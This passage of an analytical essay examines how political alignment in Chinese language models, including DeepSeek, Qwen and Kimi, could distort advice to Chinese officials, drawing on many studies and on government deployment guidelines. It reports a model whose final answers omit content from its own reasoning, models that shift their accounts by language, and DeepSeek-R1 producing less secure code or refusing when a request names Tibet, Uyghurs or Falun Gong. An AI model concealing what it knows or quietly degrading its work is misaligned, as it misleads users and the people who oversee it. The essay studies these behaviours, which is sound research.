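Both language and context change how far a model leans towards Beijing. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models reframed 16.0 percent of their answers in Chinese and 5.9 percent in English. The rate was higher in Chinese for all nine models, including the two from outside China. Ozerov found a difference in the same direction for most of the models he tested, although it was much larger in Chinese models. The state media that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese training text could explain part of the difference.

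Ozerov suspected that models also treat the language of a question as a clue to how they should answer. To test this, he added an instruction saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally made the answers less favourable to Beijing, and some models were more favourable when the instruction named mainland China instead. A Chinese official will normally ask in Chinese, through a system whose instructions may well name a Chinese government office, so foreign researchers who test the same model in English probably get more candid answers than the official does.

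A model's answers can change with the language of the question for reasons that aren't political. In a 2026 test, Amplifying asked the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 and the American model Claude Sonnet 5 to recommend technology such as map and hosting services. When asked in English, each model picked Chinese suppliers as its first choice less than 2 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese, that share was 17 to 28 times as large. Because the American model shifted along with the Chinese ones, the most likely explanation is that all three based their recommendations on where the language suggested the user was, since a programmer in China needs services that work there.

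One study found the opposite effect of language. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, takes as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. This is weak evidence, because the other Chinese models differed by at most one question between languages in the scores he highlights. He also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, so DeepSeek may have adapted its answers to a Taiwanese reader.

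Models seem to show less political lean when they work as agents. Ozerov ran Chinese models inside the software that programmers use for coding agents, which gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The models typically refused less often and endorsed official positions less often. Perhaps the technical instructions make the exchange less like the conversations in which developers trained the models to give approved answers. If the effect holds outside coding, an agent that searches records and runs calculations for a planning office could be less doctrinaire than the same model in a chat window.

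Forcing models to answer only yes or no also changed the results, sometimes a great deal, and the models more often reasoned about what the expected answer was. An office could therefore get a different answer from a model by having it fill in a form than by asking it for an explanation. Ozerov's score counts any favourable description of the Chinese government, true or not, as a lean towards China, so it measures a model's stance more than its accuracy.

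### Politics in other countries

Chinese rules mainly target threats to the Chinese state, so a model should have little trouble with a question about press freedom in Kenya. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test that used questions like this. The institute asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, not including China, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to the economy, education, corruption, elections and human rights. Some asked for a country's position on an international issue, such as the war in Ukraine.

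Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it discussed the country in question and mentioned China only where China was relevant. It got 2 if material about China replaced much of the answer, and 3 if the answer barely discussed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. The table shows the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
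|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Kimi's answer about how Australia views the international order is an example of a high-scoring answer. An analyst would learn nothing about Australia from it, because it begins with Australia's dedication to world peace and moves at once to the leadership of the Communist Party of China and a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

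These answers depended on the topic of the question, and a country's relations with China made no visible difference. In English, Kimi failed on 69 percent of the questions about a country's treatment of political opposition, and DeepSeek on 19 percent. Both also had trouble with questions about protests, censorship and corruption. Even Qwen failed on 86 percent of the questions about a country's policy towards Taiwan. Results were worse still for questions about Taiwan itself, where 81 percent of all answers scored 2 or 3. Qwen's answer about the island's cuisine opened with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

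CEIAS suspects that the testing rules are responsible, because they require developers to prove that a model can recognise sensitive subjects. A developer might train a model to respond to the phrase "political opposition" with approved language, and the model might then do so whichever country the question is about. Qwen shows that developers can avoid this. CEIAS cites a China Media Project investigation that extracted the instructions an earlier Qwen model appeared to follow, which called for positive answers about China but neutral and objective ones about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. Such instructions would fit both the low rate in the table and the heavy reframing of Chinese subjects that Yang and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model.

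All four models gave answers rated "clear" to questions about culture, geography and education, and to most questions about economics and technology. This is the best available evidence that political alignment does not affect most practical knowledge. But the scale measured only whether China intruded on an answer, so a "clear" answer about Egypt's economy could still have been wrong. No question asked about China's own economy, so the result does not cover the subject on which a Chinese planner most needs candour.

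The exact rates deserve some caution. CEIAS relied on Claude to score the answers, with no panel of human judges. It also sent its questions through OpenRouter, which forwards them to whichever company is hosting a model. Hosts can add their own instructions or run altered versions, so some of what CEIAS attributes to Kimi or DeepSeek may come from the host. These are bigger weaknesses than asking each question only once per language, which matters little because every model's rate in the table rests on about 360 answers. The 59 percent average covers only the ten worst of the 40 topics. For comparison, CEIAS flagged 551 answers as biased, which would be about a tenth of the English ones.

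### Practical tasks with a political detail

A sensitive name can also affect a task that has nothing to do with politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the clearest case. The company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. It varied only the instruction that told the model whom it was working for, such as a hospital, a bank or an industrial control system, and some of the 121 versions added a phrase such as "based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each version and collected 30,250 answers. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so no outside filter could affect the results.

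Without any such details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. CrowdStrike correctly describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but that sounds larger than the actual difference, which is about 68 insecure programs out of 250 instead of 48. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, also led to significantly less secure code. For Falun Gong, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write any code 45 percent of the time, often after planning the program in detail. A language model judged the code. In a sample that a person had also rated, it correctly identified vulnerable code 91 percent of the time.

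CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training on the Party's values taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association lowered the quality of unrelated work. Researchers have seen comparable effects in other models, which behaved badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. CrowdStrike has no direct evidence for its explanation, and it tested a model from January 2025. But if the effect persists in newer models, it would be hard to notice. An engineer who asks for software to control a dam in Tibet has no reason to think of the request as political, and the program might run normally until someone attacked it.

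Everyday tasks can fail too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suspect a nearby inscription praising Mao was the cause. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms for Taiwan into routine work. An official could detect some of these problems by repeating a request without the place name or the customer's name and comparing the two answers. This works when the name is irrelevant, as in a request for a computer program, but not when someone asks why a policy failed in Xinjiang, because the answer depends on what happened there.

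### Economic and planning problems

No published experiment appears to have given Chinese and other models the same farming problem, or to have asked them to judge doubtful Chinese figures for growth, employment or harvests. The closest tests cover welfare reform, economic cause and effect, and public decisions in Europe. In those tests, Chinese models did about as well as others, and sometimes better.

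*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) tested policy advice most directly. Ke, Zhou and Zhao chose ten papers from a leading Chinese journal of social security research, on subjects such as pensions, care for disabled elderly people and insurance for delivery riders. They removed each paper's recommendations and gave the rest to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in Chinese, with web search switched off. Three experts then ranked the two models' proposals and the papers' original recommendations without knowing who had written which.

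DeepSeek came first on nine of the ten problems, and second to the human researchers on the other. GPT-4o came last on nine. The experts liked DeepSeek's detail. For example, it proposed that delivery riders earning less than 60 percent of the local average wage pay pension contributions on 40 or 50 percent of the usual income base, and it cited Germany's scheme for low-paid jobs as a precedent. GPT-4o was vaguer. Its slogan-like recommendation for families caring for disabled relatives was to promote respect for parents.

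The experts' criticisms of DeepSeek are more relevant to planning disasters. The experts found its proposals more expensive and riskier than the researchers' and likely to meet more resistance. Its plan for the delivery riders would have changed labour law and required every platform to deduct contributions automatically, yet the plan described the cost as controllable and predicted little opposition. China's planners in 1958 were similarly confident in sweeping schemes. But nothing in the test suggests that doctrine caused the problem in DeepSeek's answers. Ke and colleagues attribute it to the model's lack of experience of real institutions, and GPT-4o also proposed higher benefits without explaining who would pay for them.

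DeepSeek's win is weaker evidence than it looks. The models were not well matched, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not. One author works for Baichuan, a Chinese language-model developer. The team also used DeepSeek to condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, which may have removed some of the detail that the experts rewarded, although other people checked the result. Most importantly, the models worked from findings that a Chinese journal had already published, so they suggested remedies for an acknowledged problem without having to point out one that officials might prefer to hide.

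Doctrine could also affect economic advice by making a model too optimistic about state action. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They collected 878 findings from leading economics and finance journals on questions like whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring, where supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different answers. They asked 20 models to predict each finding, and 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured the interventionist view.

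| Model | Correct when evidence favours intervention | Correct when evidence favours markets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B (Alibaba) | 75.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3-32B (Alibaba) | 72.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 75.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 65.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 68.4% | 71.7% |

The Qwen models tilt strongly towards intervention, but Meta's and OpenAI's models in the table tilt by a similar amount, so Chinese doctrine is unlikely to be the main cause, though it might contribute. In Qwen 3-8B the gap grew from 9.9 points before fine-tuning to 20.3 points after it, and the researchers cannot tell which part of the fine-tuning widened it. They tested no model from DeepSeek or Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. The findings come from ordinary economic research, so "intervention" here means policies like health insurance and welfare benefits, which are very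 different from the communes.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums on taxes, health care, farming and other matters, and told them to vote yes or no. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte on 88 percent of the proposals. The most unusual results came from Western models. Grok rejected 94 percent of the proposals and Mistral's model 83 percent, whether the proposals came from the left or the right. In a separate questionnaire given to 66 models, a model's country of origin did not predict its position. The models may have memorized some of the referendum results from their training data, but that would not explain why they agreed with one party more than another.

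A Chinese developer has no reason to interfere with a model's answers about a Swiss referendum, or about how to divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, the task that *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) gave DeepSeek and three American models. Such tests can show whether alignment has damaged a model's general judgement, and so far there is little sign that it has. Even Chinese values have had surprisingly little influence on Chinese models' answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries on two surveys of moral and social values. All twenty models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese, and asking them in Chinese changed this only slightly.

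A Chinese official who asks DeepSeek to redesign pension contributions for delivery riders will probably get a useful draft that underestimates the cost. The answer is likely to be less useful if the official asks why the riders are protesting, or whether local managers are stealing the contributions. Protest and corruption are among the subjects on which Chinese models recited official phrases, even when asked about foreign countries, and they are also often how a government learns that a plan has gone wrong. It is not known whether the models would be equally evasive about a false employment figure or an inflated harvest report.

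## Whether the models lack the facts or withhold them

A model that gives an evasive answer about unpaid wages may have learned about them in pre-training and then learned in fine-tuning not to mention them, or its training text may never have covered them. The user can't tell which from the answer. A government can fix the first problem far more easily than the second. It could run a less restricted version for its own staff, since the 2023 Measures exempt models that do not serve the public and fine-tuning takes much less data than pre-training. If the facts were never in the training text, removing the restriction would make the model sound franker without supplying them.

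Some gaps fall between lacking a fact and withholding it. The training text may contain the fact but repeat the official version so much more often that the model gives that version instead.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer leaves out anything in the reasoning. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. They added 20 topics unrelated to China for comparison.

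Twelve of the sensitive topics (1.9 percent) produced an error message or a blank. On another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning used the topic's key words but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with the 20 unrelated topics. That comparison is weak on its own, because even if the true rate for unrelated topics were also 11 percent, a sample of 20 would contain no cases about one time in ten. But answers on sensitive topics also kept significantly fewer of the key words overall, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

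The omissions were most common on the legal system, politics and history. Qiu and colleagues found none on technology, or on the environment and rural issues. A second measure was less reassuring for agricultural planning. It recorded how far each answer departed from what the reasoning would lead a reader to expect. Answers on the 15 environmental and rural topics departed significantly further than answers on unrelated topics, perhaps because the model diluted the point or changed the subject.

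The wording also shifted. In 52 answers about specific events, the word "transparency" was missing although the reasoning pointed towards it, and "data" was missing from 70 answers on general themes. "Innovation", a word the *People's Daily* uses often, appeared more often than expected in 49 answers and less often in only 17.

The audit checked which words appeared but did not check whether the reasoning was true. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered some form of censorship, yet answers on history matched the reasoning closely. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning had already drifted away from the question because of a filter, the training text or both. Comparing reasoning with answers may therefore miss much of what is wrong in the models' accounts of the famine.

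### Restrictions in the downloaded model

Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, so the company's filters could have caused some of these results. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1, which anyone can download, restricts its answers even on other people's computers, where those filters cannot be the cause. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 would not answer properly but that three American models treated as harmless. R1 answered 97.3 percent of these with a set statement favourable to China and refused the rest, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases. A ministry that installs R1 on its own servers therefore also installs the restriction, and would have to remove it deliberately.

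Naseh and colleagues then put 30 new questions to R1 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 restricted every answer on 66 of the subjects. The Great Leap Forward, the best-known planning disaster in Chinese history, had one of the lowest restriction rates, but R1 still restricted 20 of its 30 answers. The lower rate fits the Party's own willingness to criticise the campaign.

The best sign that R1 withholds facts it has learned is that V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, restricted its answers to only 13.4 percent of the 10,000 questions. Both models were built on the same pre-trained model, so if the pre-training text had contained nothing on these subjects, V3 should have struggled as well. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed to answer. They also counted only refusals and set statements as restrictions, so some of V3's other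 answers may have been wrong. Even so, the drop from 100 percent to 13 is hard to explain unless most of R1's restriction came from training after the pre-training stage.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. None of them restricted more than 0.3 percent of the questions. Two county offices that report using "DeepSeek R1" could therefore get very different answers about the same protest, depending on which version their computers can run.

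*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reaches a similar conclusion about Qwen3 models because they occasionally answered questions about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests correctly, though many of their answers were false.

### Qwen3's different instructions for China

When China Media Project asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation, the model answered that the world views China "increasingly positively". It did not mention that 2025 Pew Research Center surveys had found views of China broadly negative, though improving. The instructions that CEIAS cited come from China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026). The model appeared to apply these instructions to itself, and they were positive for China but neutral for three other countries. On human rights, the model was to stress China's progress and avoid direct references to Western standards,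 while for other countries it was to list both good and bad points.

Qwen3 generated these lists itself. They are not an Alibaba document, so the model may have made up instructions that happened to fit its answers. China Media Project says the method is still being tested. The contrast between countries is more informative than the exact wording of the lists. It suggests that the model can weigh good against bad for Belgium, and that something other than a lack of ability stops it from doing so for China. It doesn't show how much the model knows about China's failures.

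In an earlier test, China Media Project asked one Qwen3 model whether negative foreign opinion is a risk to China's national security, three times each in Chinese, Danish and English (*Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, 2025). In Chinese and Danish, the model discussed the question from several angles, including China's use of state media and Confucius Institutes to influence opinion abroad. In English, it gave set statements that blamed misinformation and smears. The same weights produced all nine answers, so the English ones left out material the model had available.

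One question can't show how common this is. The result also reverses the usual pattern, in which Chinese models lean further towards Beijing when the user writes in Chinese. On this subject, a Chinese official would have got a better answer than a foreign diplomat.

### State media in the training text

American companies have no duty to uphold the core socialist values, yet their models' answers about China's government are also more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues trace much of this difference to the models' training text.

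More than 3.1 million of the roughly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, matched articles in a set of about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from the Party's study app. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. A match required a score of at least 0.2 for shared five-word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two documents with 100 different sequences each would have to share 20 of them.

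The matches were concentrated in politics. Documents about football or the weather matched official wording at about the average rate, while those that mentioned leaders, institutions or economic development matched between 3.28 and 23.98 percent of the time. Even text about the economy, which matters more to a planner than praise of Xi Jinping, was at least twice as likely to match as the average document. Text that repeats official wording may be true, but it adds no independent evidence.

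Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 on scripted news and, separately, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects from the same dates. The scripted news shifted the model's answers more, so its subject matter alone cannot explain the effect. A version trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web pages still called China an autocracy.

The shift was strongest in Chinese and carried over more to Japanese than to languages that share fewer characters with Chinese. This suggests the new training added a second account without fully erasing the first, so a user who asks in another language may still get the older one.

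In a test of the commercial model GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers without knowing which had come from a question in Chinese. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they did so about half the time. In a separate test with a language model as judge, the figure was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, so greater capability did not remove the bias.

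Waight and colleagues then looked beyond China, at 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75 percent of the time for countries in the worst category of press freedom, and 54 percent of the time for those in the best. Countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the training experiment.

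Models are more exposed to state media in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, puts state media at up to 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. An official in Xinjiang who asks a model about local conditions in Uyghur may get an answer based heavily on what the government has published about them.

Reference works add to the imbalance. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) counts more than 27 million entries in Baidu Baike, the government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, and 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, which the government blocks.

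Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were to governments, but did not test whether a model trained on state media gives a wrong figure for steel output. Their study provides strong evidence of a skew in political judgements but little evidence about technical facts.

### Yang's experiment with an AI censor

Where people are afraid to write, there may be no other accounts for official text to outweigh. Eddie Yang, who also worked on the study by Waight and colleagues, tested how this self-censorship affects an AI censor, a program that the state itself would want to work well.

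The AI censor's job was to recognise politically sensitive posts. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with the sensitivity model of an unnamed Chinese social media company. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive remarks or disguise them, so the AI has few clear examples to learn from. In a crisis they speak more openly, and their posts differ from those it was trained on.

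More posts of the same kind barely helped. Posts by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, which was not censored, improved the program's accuracy significantly.

A simplified calculation, which is not Yang's, shows why more data fails to help a planner who wants to measure discontent. Let a be the share of people with a complaint, and c the share of those people who stay silent or whose posts the censors delete. If everyone else posts once about something harmless, then

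share of posts that complain = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)].

Suppose 40 percent of people have a complaint.

| Complaints that never appear (c) | Share of visible posts that complain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

When c is 90 percent, a model trained on ten times as many posts would estimate the 6.3 percent more precisely but get no closer to the true figure of 40 percent. A planner who knew c could calculate the true figure, but fear varies by county and people have good reason not to admit to it. Tan Zhenlin had the same difficulty estimating the 1958 harvest.

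*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) describes an exchange of data between autocracies and democracies. Censored and scripted text from autocracies affects AI in democracies, and open discussion in democracies gives autocracies information they can use for repression. A state-aligned adviser could also benefit from that open discussion, although the Chinese rule against collecting data from sources with too much "illegal and unhealthy" content would exclude many of the most useful sites.

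Foreign text is also an imperfect substitute. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that it is only partly useful to censors, because users inside China rely on coded language that differs from political discussion on Western platforms. The limit is more serious for planners, because someone in Toronto can write freely about the Communist Party without knowing whether a factory in Henan paid its workers this month.

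### Statistics that no model has

A fact can also be missing from every model because nobody recorded it, or because an official falsified the record before anyone else saw it, and choosing a different model does not fix this. If language models had existed in 1958, Mao could have learned from one trained abroad without political restrictions that the most extravagant reported yields were physically impossible. He could not have learned from it how much grain Henan had really harvested, because the corrected figures came later.

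A test of honesty would not catch a model repeating a false harvest figure, since the model is reporting its source accurately. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that companies selling surveillance systems to the state may overstate how reliable those systems are, so leaders can come to trust a measurement more as it passes through more software.

A model may lack facts about youth unemployment in China for several reasons. Zhang Dandan's estimate disappeared from the Chinese magazine's website, but foreign news reports preserved it, so a developer could recover it by including those reports in the model's data. The statistics bureau may have kept collecting figures after it suspended the official series, and if so, a ministry could give its own model access to them. If the bureau stopped collecting them, or if local offices recorded idle graduates as employed, no model could supply the correct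 figure.

| What is wrong | Would a less restricted model help? | What else could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the fact but withholds it | Yes | A related model that answers the question |
| Official text outweighs other accounts | Partly | More varied training text, or asking in another language |
| Censors removed the fact from the Chinese web | Only if its training text includes foreign sources | Foreign sources, through training or search |
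| The government has the fact but has not published it | No | Access to internal records |
| Nobody recorded the fact, or someone falsified it | No | A new and honest count |

### Which causes of the famine these gaps resemble

A model that withholds facts most resembles the officials who kept silent after watching the Party punish its critics. Xue Muqiao's statisticians had real grain figures and did not volunteer them, much as R1 can leave out of its answer what it has written in its reasoning. Removing a model's restrictions is easier than getting a frightened statistician to speak, because a model has no family or career at risk. But the official who asks for an unrestricted version does have these at risk, and few would have asked in a year like 1959.

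The state media in CulturaX are closer to the false premise about collective farming, because they can make an official belief seem like common knowledge. But the favourable answers concern leaders and institutions, and nobody has shown that this text gives models a mistaken theory of production like the one behind the communes. The resemblance is therefore weaker than one might expect from the amount of state media.

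In 1958, Beijing had only its own officials' reports and no independent way to check them. Yang's experiment is relevant here because an AI that learns from censored posts depends on a similarly incomplete record, and foreign text can restore only part of what is missing.

The false harvest reports correspond to data falsified at source, the kind of error that a less restricted model would do the least to correct. A government could remove every political restriction from the models its planners use and still give those models harvest figures that a county invented.

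## Which models officials use and whether their errors would be shared

In February 2025, An Wei, the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, told senior city officials to master models such as DeepSeek and use them for decisions and analysis. Zhengzhou is the capital of Henan, a province that in 1958 reported nearly three times the grain it had harvested. The Star describes a training manual from the local political research department on how AI could help the department in its work as "an adviser and assistant" to the city's Party committee. Chinese officials had not previously received such advice about a particular model.

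A county secretary in 1958 invented his own harvest figure. If his successors ask the same few models, many of them could make the same mistake at once. The harm from such a shared error would depend on whether officials use the models for advice at all, and whether their superiors have another source that could reveal the error.

### Paperwork, public enquiries and advice

The Chinese think tank Zhiding counted at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by March 2025. According to Thome, Guiyang used it to answer residents' questions, handle a public hotline and dispatch emergency services, while Beijing's version helped businesses with registration forms. Shenzhen gave every city agency access to R1 through the government's cloud. EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) lists decision-making among the intended uses. According to Sixth Tone, officials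 in the city's Futian district said that preparing a customised document took minutes instead of five days.

The Jamestown Foundation reports that a county Party secretary in Guangxi ordered cadres to download DeepSeek, and that a district official in Shaanxi called adopting AI "not optional but mandatory". The foundation also found that some journalists treat DeepSeek as a safe source on sensitive subjects, because quoting it spares them responsibility for the wording. An official who has to explain a failed policy might like DeepSeek for the same reason.

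The best-documented case from 2026 is a model that checks public tenders in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that the city's trading centre and the company iFLYTEK trained it on 290 legal documents and 82.9 terabytes of past tenders and other data. Since the start of 2025 it has checked about 36,000 tender documents and flagged 3,264 doubtful clauses. In one sewer project it found that two supposedly independent bids shared 456 passages, 101 images and 44 typing errors. Local officials credit such alerts with helping to solve 324 cases of collusion.

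Other uses are more modest. *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (People's Daily, 2026) describes an official in Beijing's Miyun district who bought access to a model and used it to build a flood-control program in about a month, for just over 20 yuan. In Suqian, AI assistants answer residents' questions about social security and school places, and pass their complaints to local staff.

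None of these accounts describes a planner who set a budget or a production target on a model's advice. Vendors and analysts expect government models to give policy advice, according to Colville's *China Chatbot 20*, a newsletter from May 2025, but almost all the published uses involve enquiries, paperwork and monitoring. The published record is biased because most of it comes from state media and from governments describing their own successes. It also leaves out officials' private use of chatbots, such as asking whether a steel plant is worth saving.

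### The October 2025 guidelines

On 10 October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, national guidance on how governments should use these models. The National Development and Reform Commission is the successor to the commission that drew up China's five-year plans under Mao. The guidelines serve as a reference for government departments and recommend no particular model or company. They list thirteen uses in four groups.

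| Group | Uses |
|---|---|
| Government services | Answering questions; help with paperwork; matching people and firms to policies that benefit them |
| Social governance | Inspection with drones, cameras and sensors; support for law enforcement; prediction of market risks |
| Office work | Drafting documents; finding information; assigning tasks |
| Assisted decision-making | Disaster warning; emergency response; policy assessment; review of projects |

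Policy assessment is the use closest to what China's leaders needed in 1959. A model is meant to analyse public feedback, market reactions, economic indicators and people's satisfaction, then judge how far a policy has met its aims and what problems it may have. Done well, this would tell a minister that a programme was failing before the damage spread. But censors have already filtered the public feedback, and local officials supply many of the indicators.

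Under the guidelines, departments should use only models that have completed filing for general tasks, such as answering questions and drafting documents. For complex tasks, such as predicting market risks, they may train a specialist model on expert knowledge and data from the field. A specialist model could provide far more information about a province's debts than any public chatbot, but its answers would not necessarily be franker. Colville explains that a government model normally starts as a company's general model, which engineers then fine-tune with extra data. After fine-tuning, the model may still avoid whatever the company trained it to avoid.

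Several provisions of the guidelines extend the content rules to government use. Departments that provide model services must comply with the 2023 Measures, which by themselves exempt organisations that don't serve the public. The guidelines don't limit this duty to public services, so a ministry has less room for an unrestricted internal model than it would under the Measures alone. Departments should also decide which questions a model answers or refuses, and catch "sensitive content". When approving training data, they should draw on the news media's experience of content review. Chinese news media are under Party control, and the *People's Daily* group already sells approved training text. Their experience is an odd guide for a model meant to assess policy, because their editors' work includes deciding which policy failures the public may read about.

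Provinces may run models centrally and offer them to the governments below them. Prefectures must follow their province's requirements, and counties should in principle use the same models as the government above them instead of building their own. National ministries are to explore training single specialist models for their fields. The regulators want to avoid waste, security gaps and "model silos", and their concern about money is reasonable. The chief technology officer of China Unicom, a telecoms company, said that many local bureaus lacked resources and simply ran the standard version of DeepSeek, according to Colville. The Miyun official's 20-yuan program suggests that officials follow the guidelines loosely.

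The safeguards are based on the principle that a model's role is "supportive". Warnings about the model's limits must appear on screen, and departments must label its output. To prevent errors, departments can have people review answers, filter output as the model produces it, or check one model against others. They should also avoid "forced or ineffective usage". The Guangxi secretary's order to download DeepSeek seems to be an example of this. However, no rule specifies which decisions need a second opinion, or requires anyone to form a view before reading the model's answer.

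Another safeguard could make officials less candid. Departments must verify users' identities, keep logs and audit them regularly. These measures protect against leaks and misuse, but an official who asks whether the governor's favourite project is losing money would leave the question on record under his name.

### Five reviewers and one model

Suppose five officials review a plan that contains a serious mistake, and each has a 30 percent chance of catching it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five instead put the plan to the same model, which also has a 30 percent chance of catching the mistake, and accept its answer, the chance falls to 30 percent. The plan carries five signatures either way, so the minister who receives it can't tell from them whether the reviews were independent.

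Hefei's review panels fall somewhere between these cases. When the city assessed a tender for elevators, the model wrote a report in 15 minutes, a task that takes five experts three and a half hours. The five experts then examined its findings and approved them unanimously. Experts later reviewed 657 cases and gave unanimous approval in 91.17 percent of them. Agreement can be high because the model is right or because experts who have read its report focus on the same points. The other 58 or so cases suggest that the experts do not approve everything.

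The calculation also assumes that the model is no better than a single official. It is probably much better at detecting collusion, since few people would notice 44 shared typing errors in two long documents. A model that caught 90 percent of mistakes would catch more than the five independent officials combined. Sharing a model does the most harm on subjects where the model is unlikely to find the mistake, and political alignment can create such subjects.

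Human reviewers were not independent in 1958 either, and five frightened officials may do no better than one. But provinces exaggerated their harvests by very different amounts, so someone in Beijing who compared neighbouring provinces might have questioned the figures. A shared model could give every province a similar error, which such a comparison would not reveal.

A shared error could also distort a province's figures. Suppose 100 counties of equal size each misjudge their unemployment rate by about 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, with some too high and some too low, they largely cancel, and the provincial average is typically off by only 5 / √100, or half a point. If a shared model leads every county to underestimate the rate by 5 points, the provincial average is also 5 points too low, however many counties contribute. But once the province discovers the shared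 error, it can correct all 100 counties' estimates at once.

### Whether a second model would help

Checking one model against others, as the regulators suggest, works only if the models make different mistakes. Chinese companies write their question banks to cover the same list of risks, so their models are likely to share some blind spots.

Let s be the share of mistakes that every model misses because all of them learned the same restriction. On the remaining mistakes, each model has an independent chance r of success. To keep each model's overall record at 30 percent, r must equal 0.3 / (1 − s). The chance that at least one of n models catches a mistake is then

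(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].

| Mistakes that every model misses (s) | One model | Two models | Five models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 51% | 83% | over 99% |
| 20% | 30% | 49% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When the models share half of all mistakes, using twenty models instead of five adds almost no benefit. A ministry that tested each model separately would find the same 30 percent error rate in every row, so it would have to compare which mistakes each model missed to detect the shared ones.

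Nobody has published such a comparison for Chinese economic policy, but tests on other subjects suggest that s varies widely. In the CEIAS test, Kimi's Mandarin answers about foreign countries went wrong far more often than Qwen's, so an analyst using both models would often have noticed the problem. On policy towards Taiwan, even Qwen usually failed, so comparing the two would have helped much less. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a similar result for one-party rule. Three Chinese chatbots were asked the same questions in simplified Chinese, and all three repeated the Party's description of its own system.

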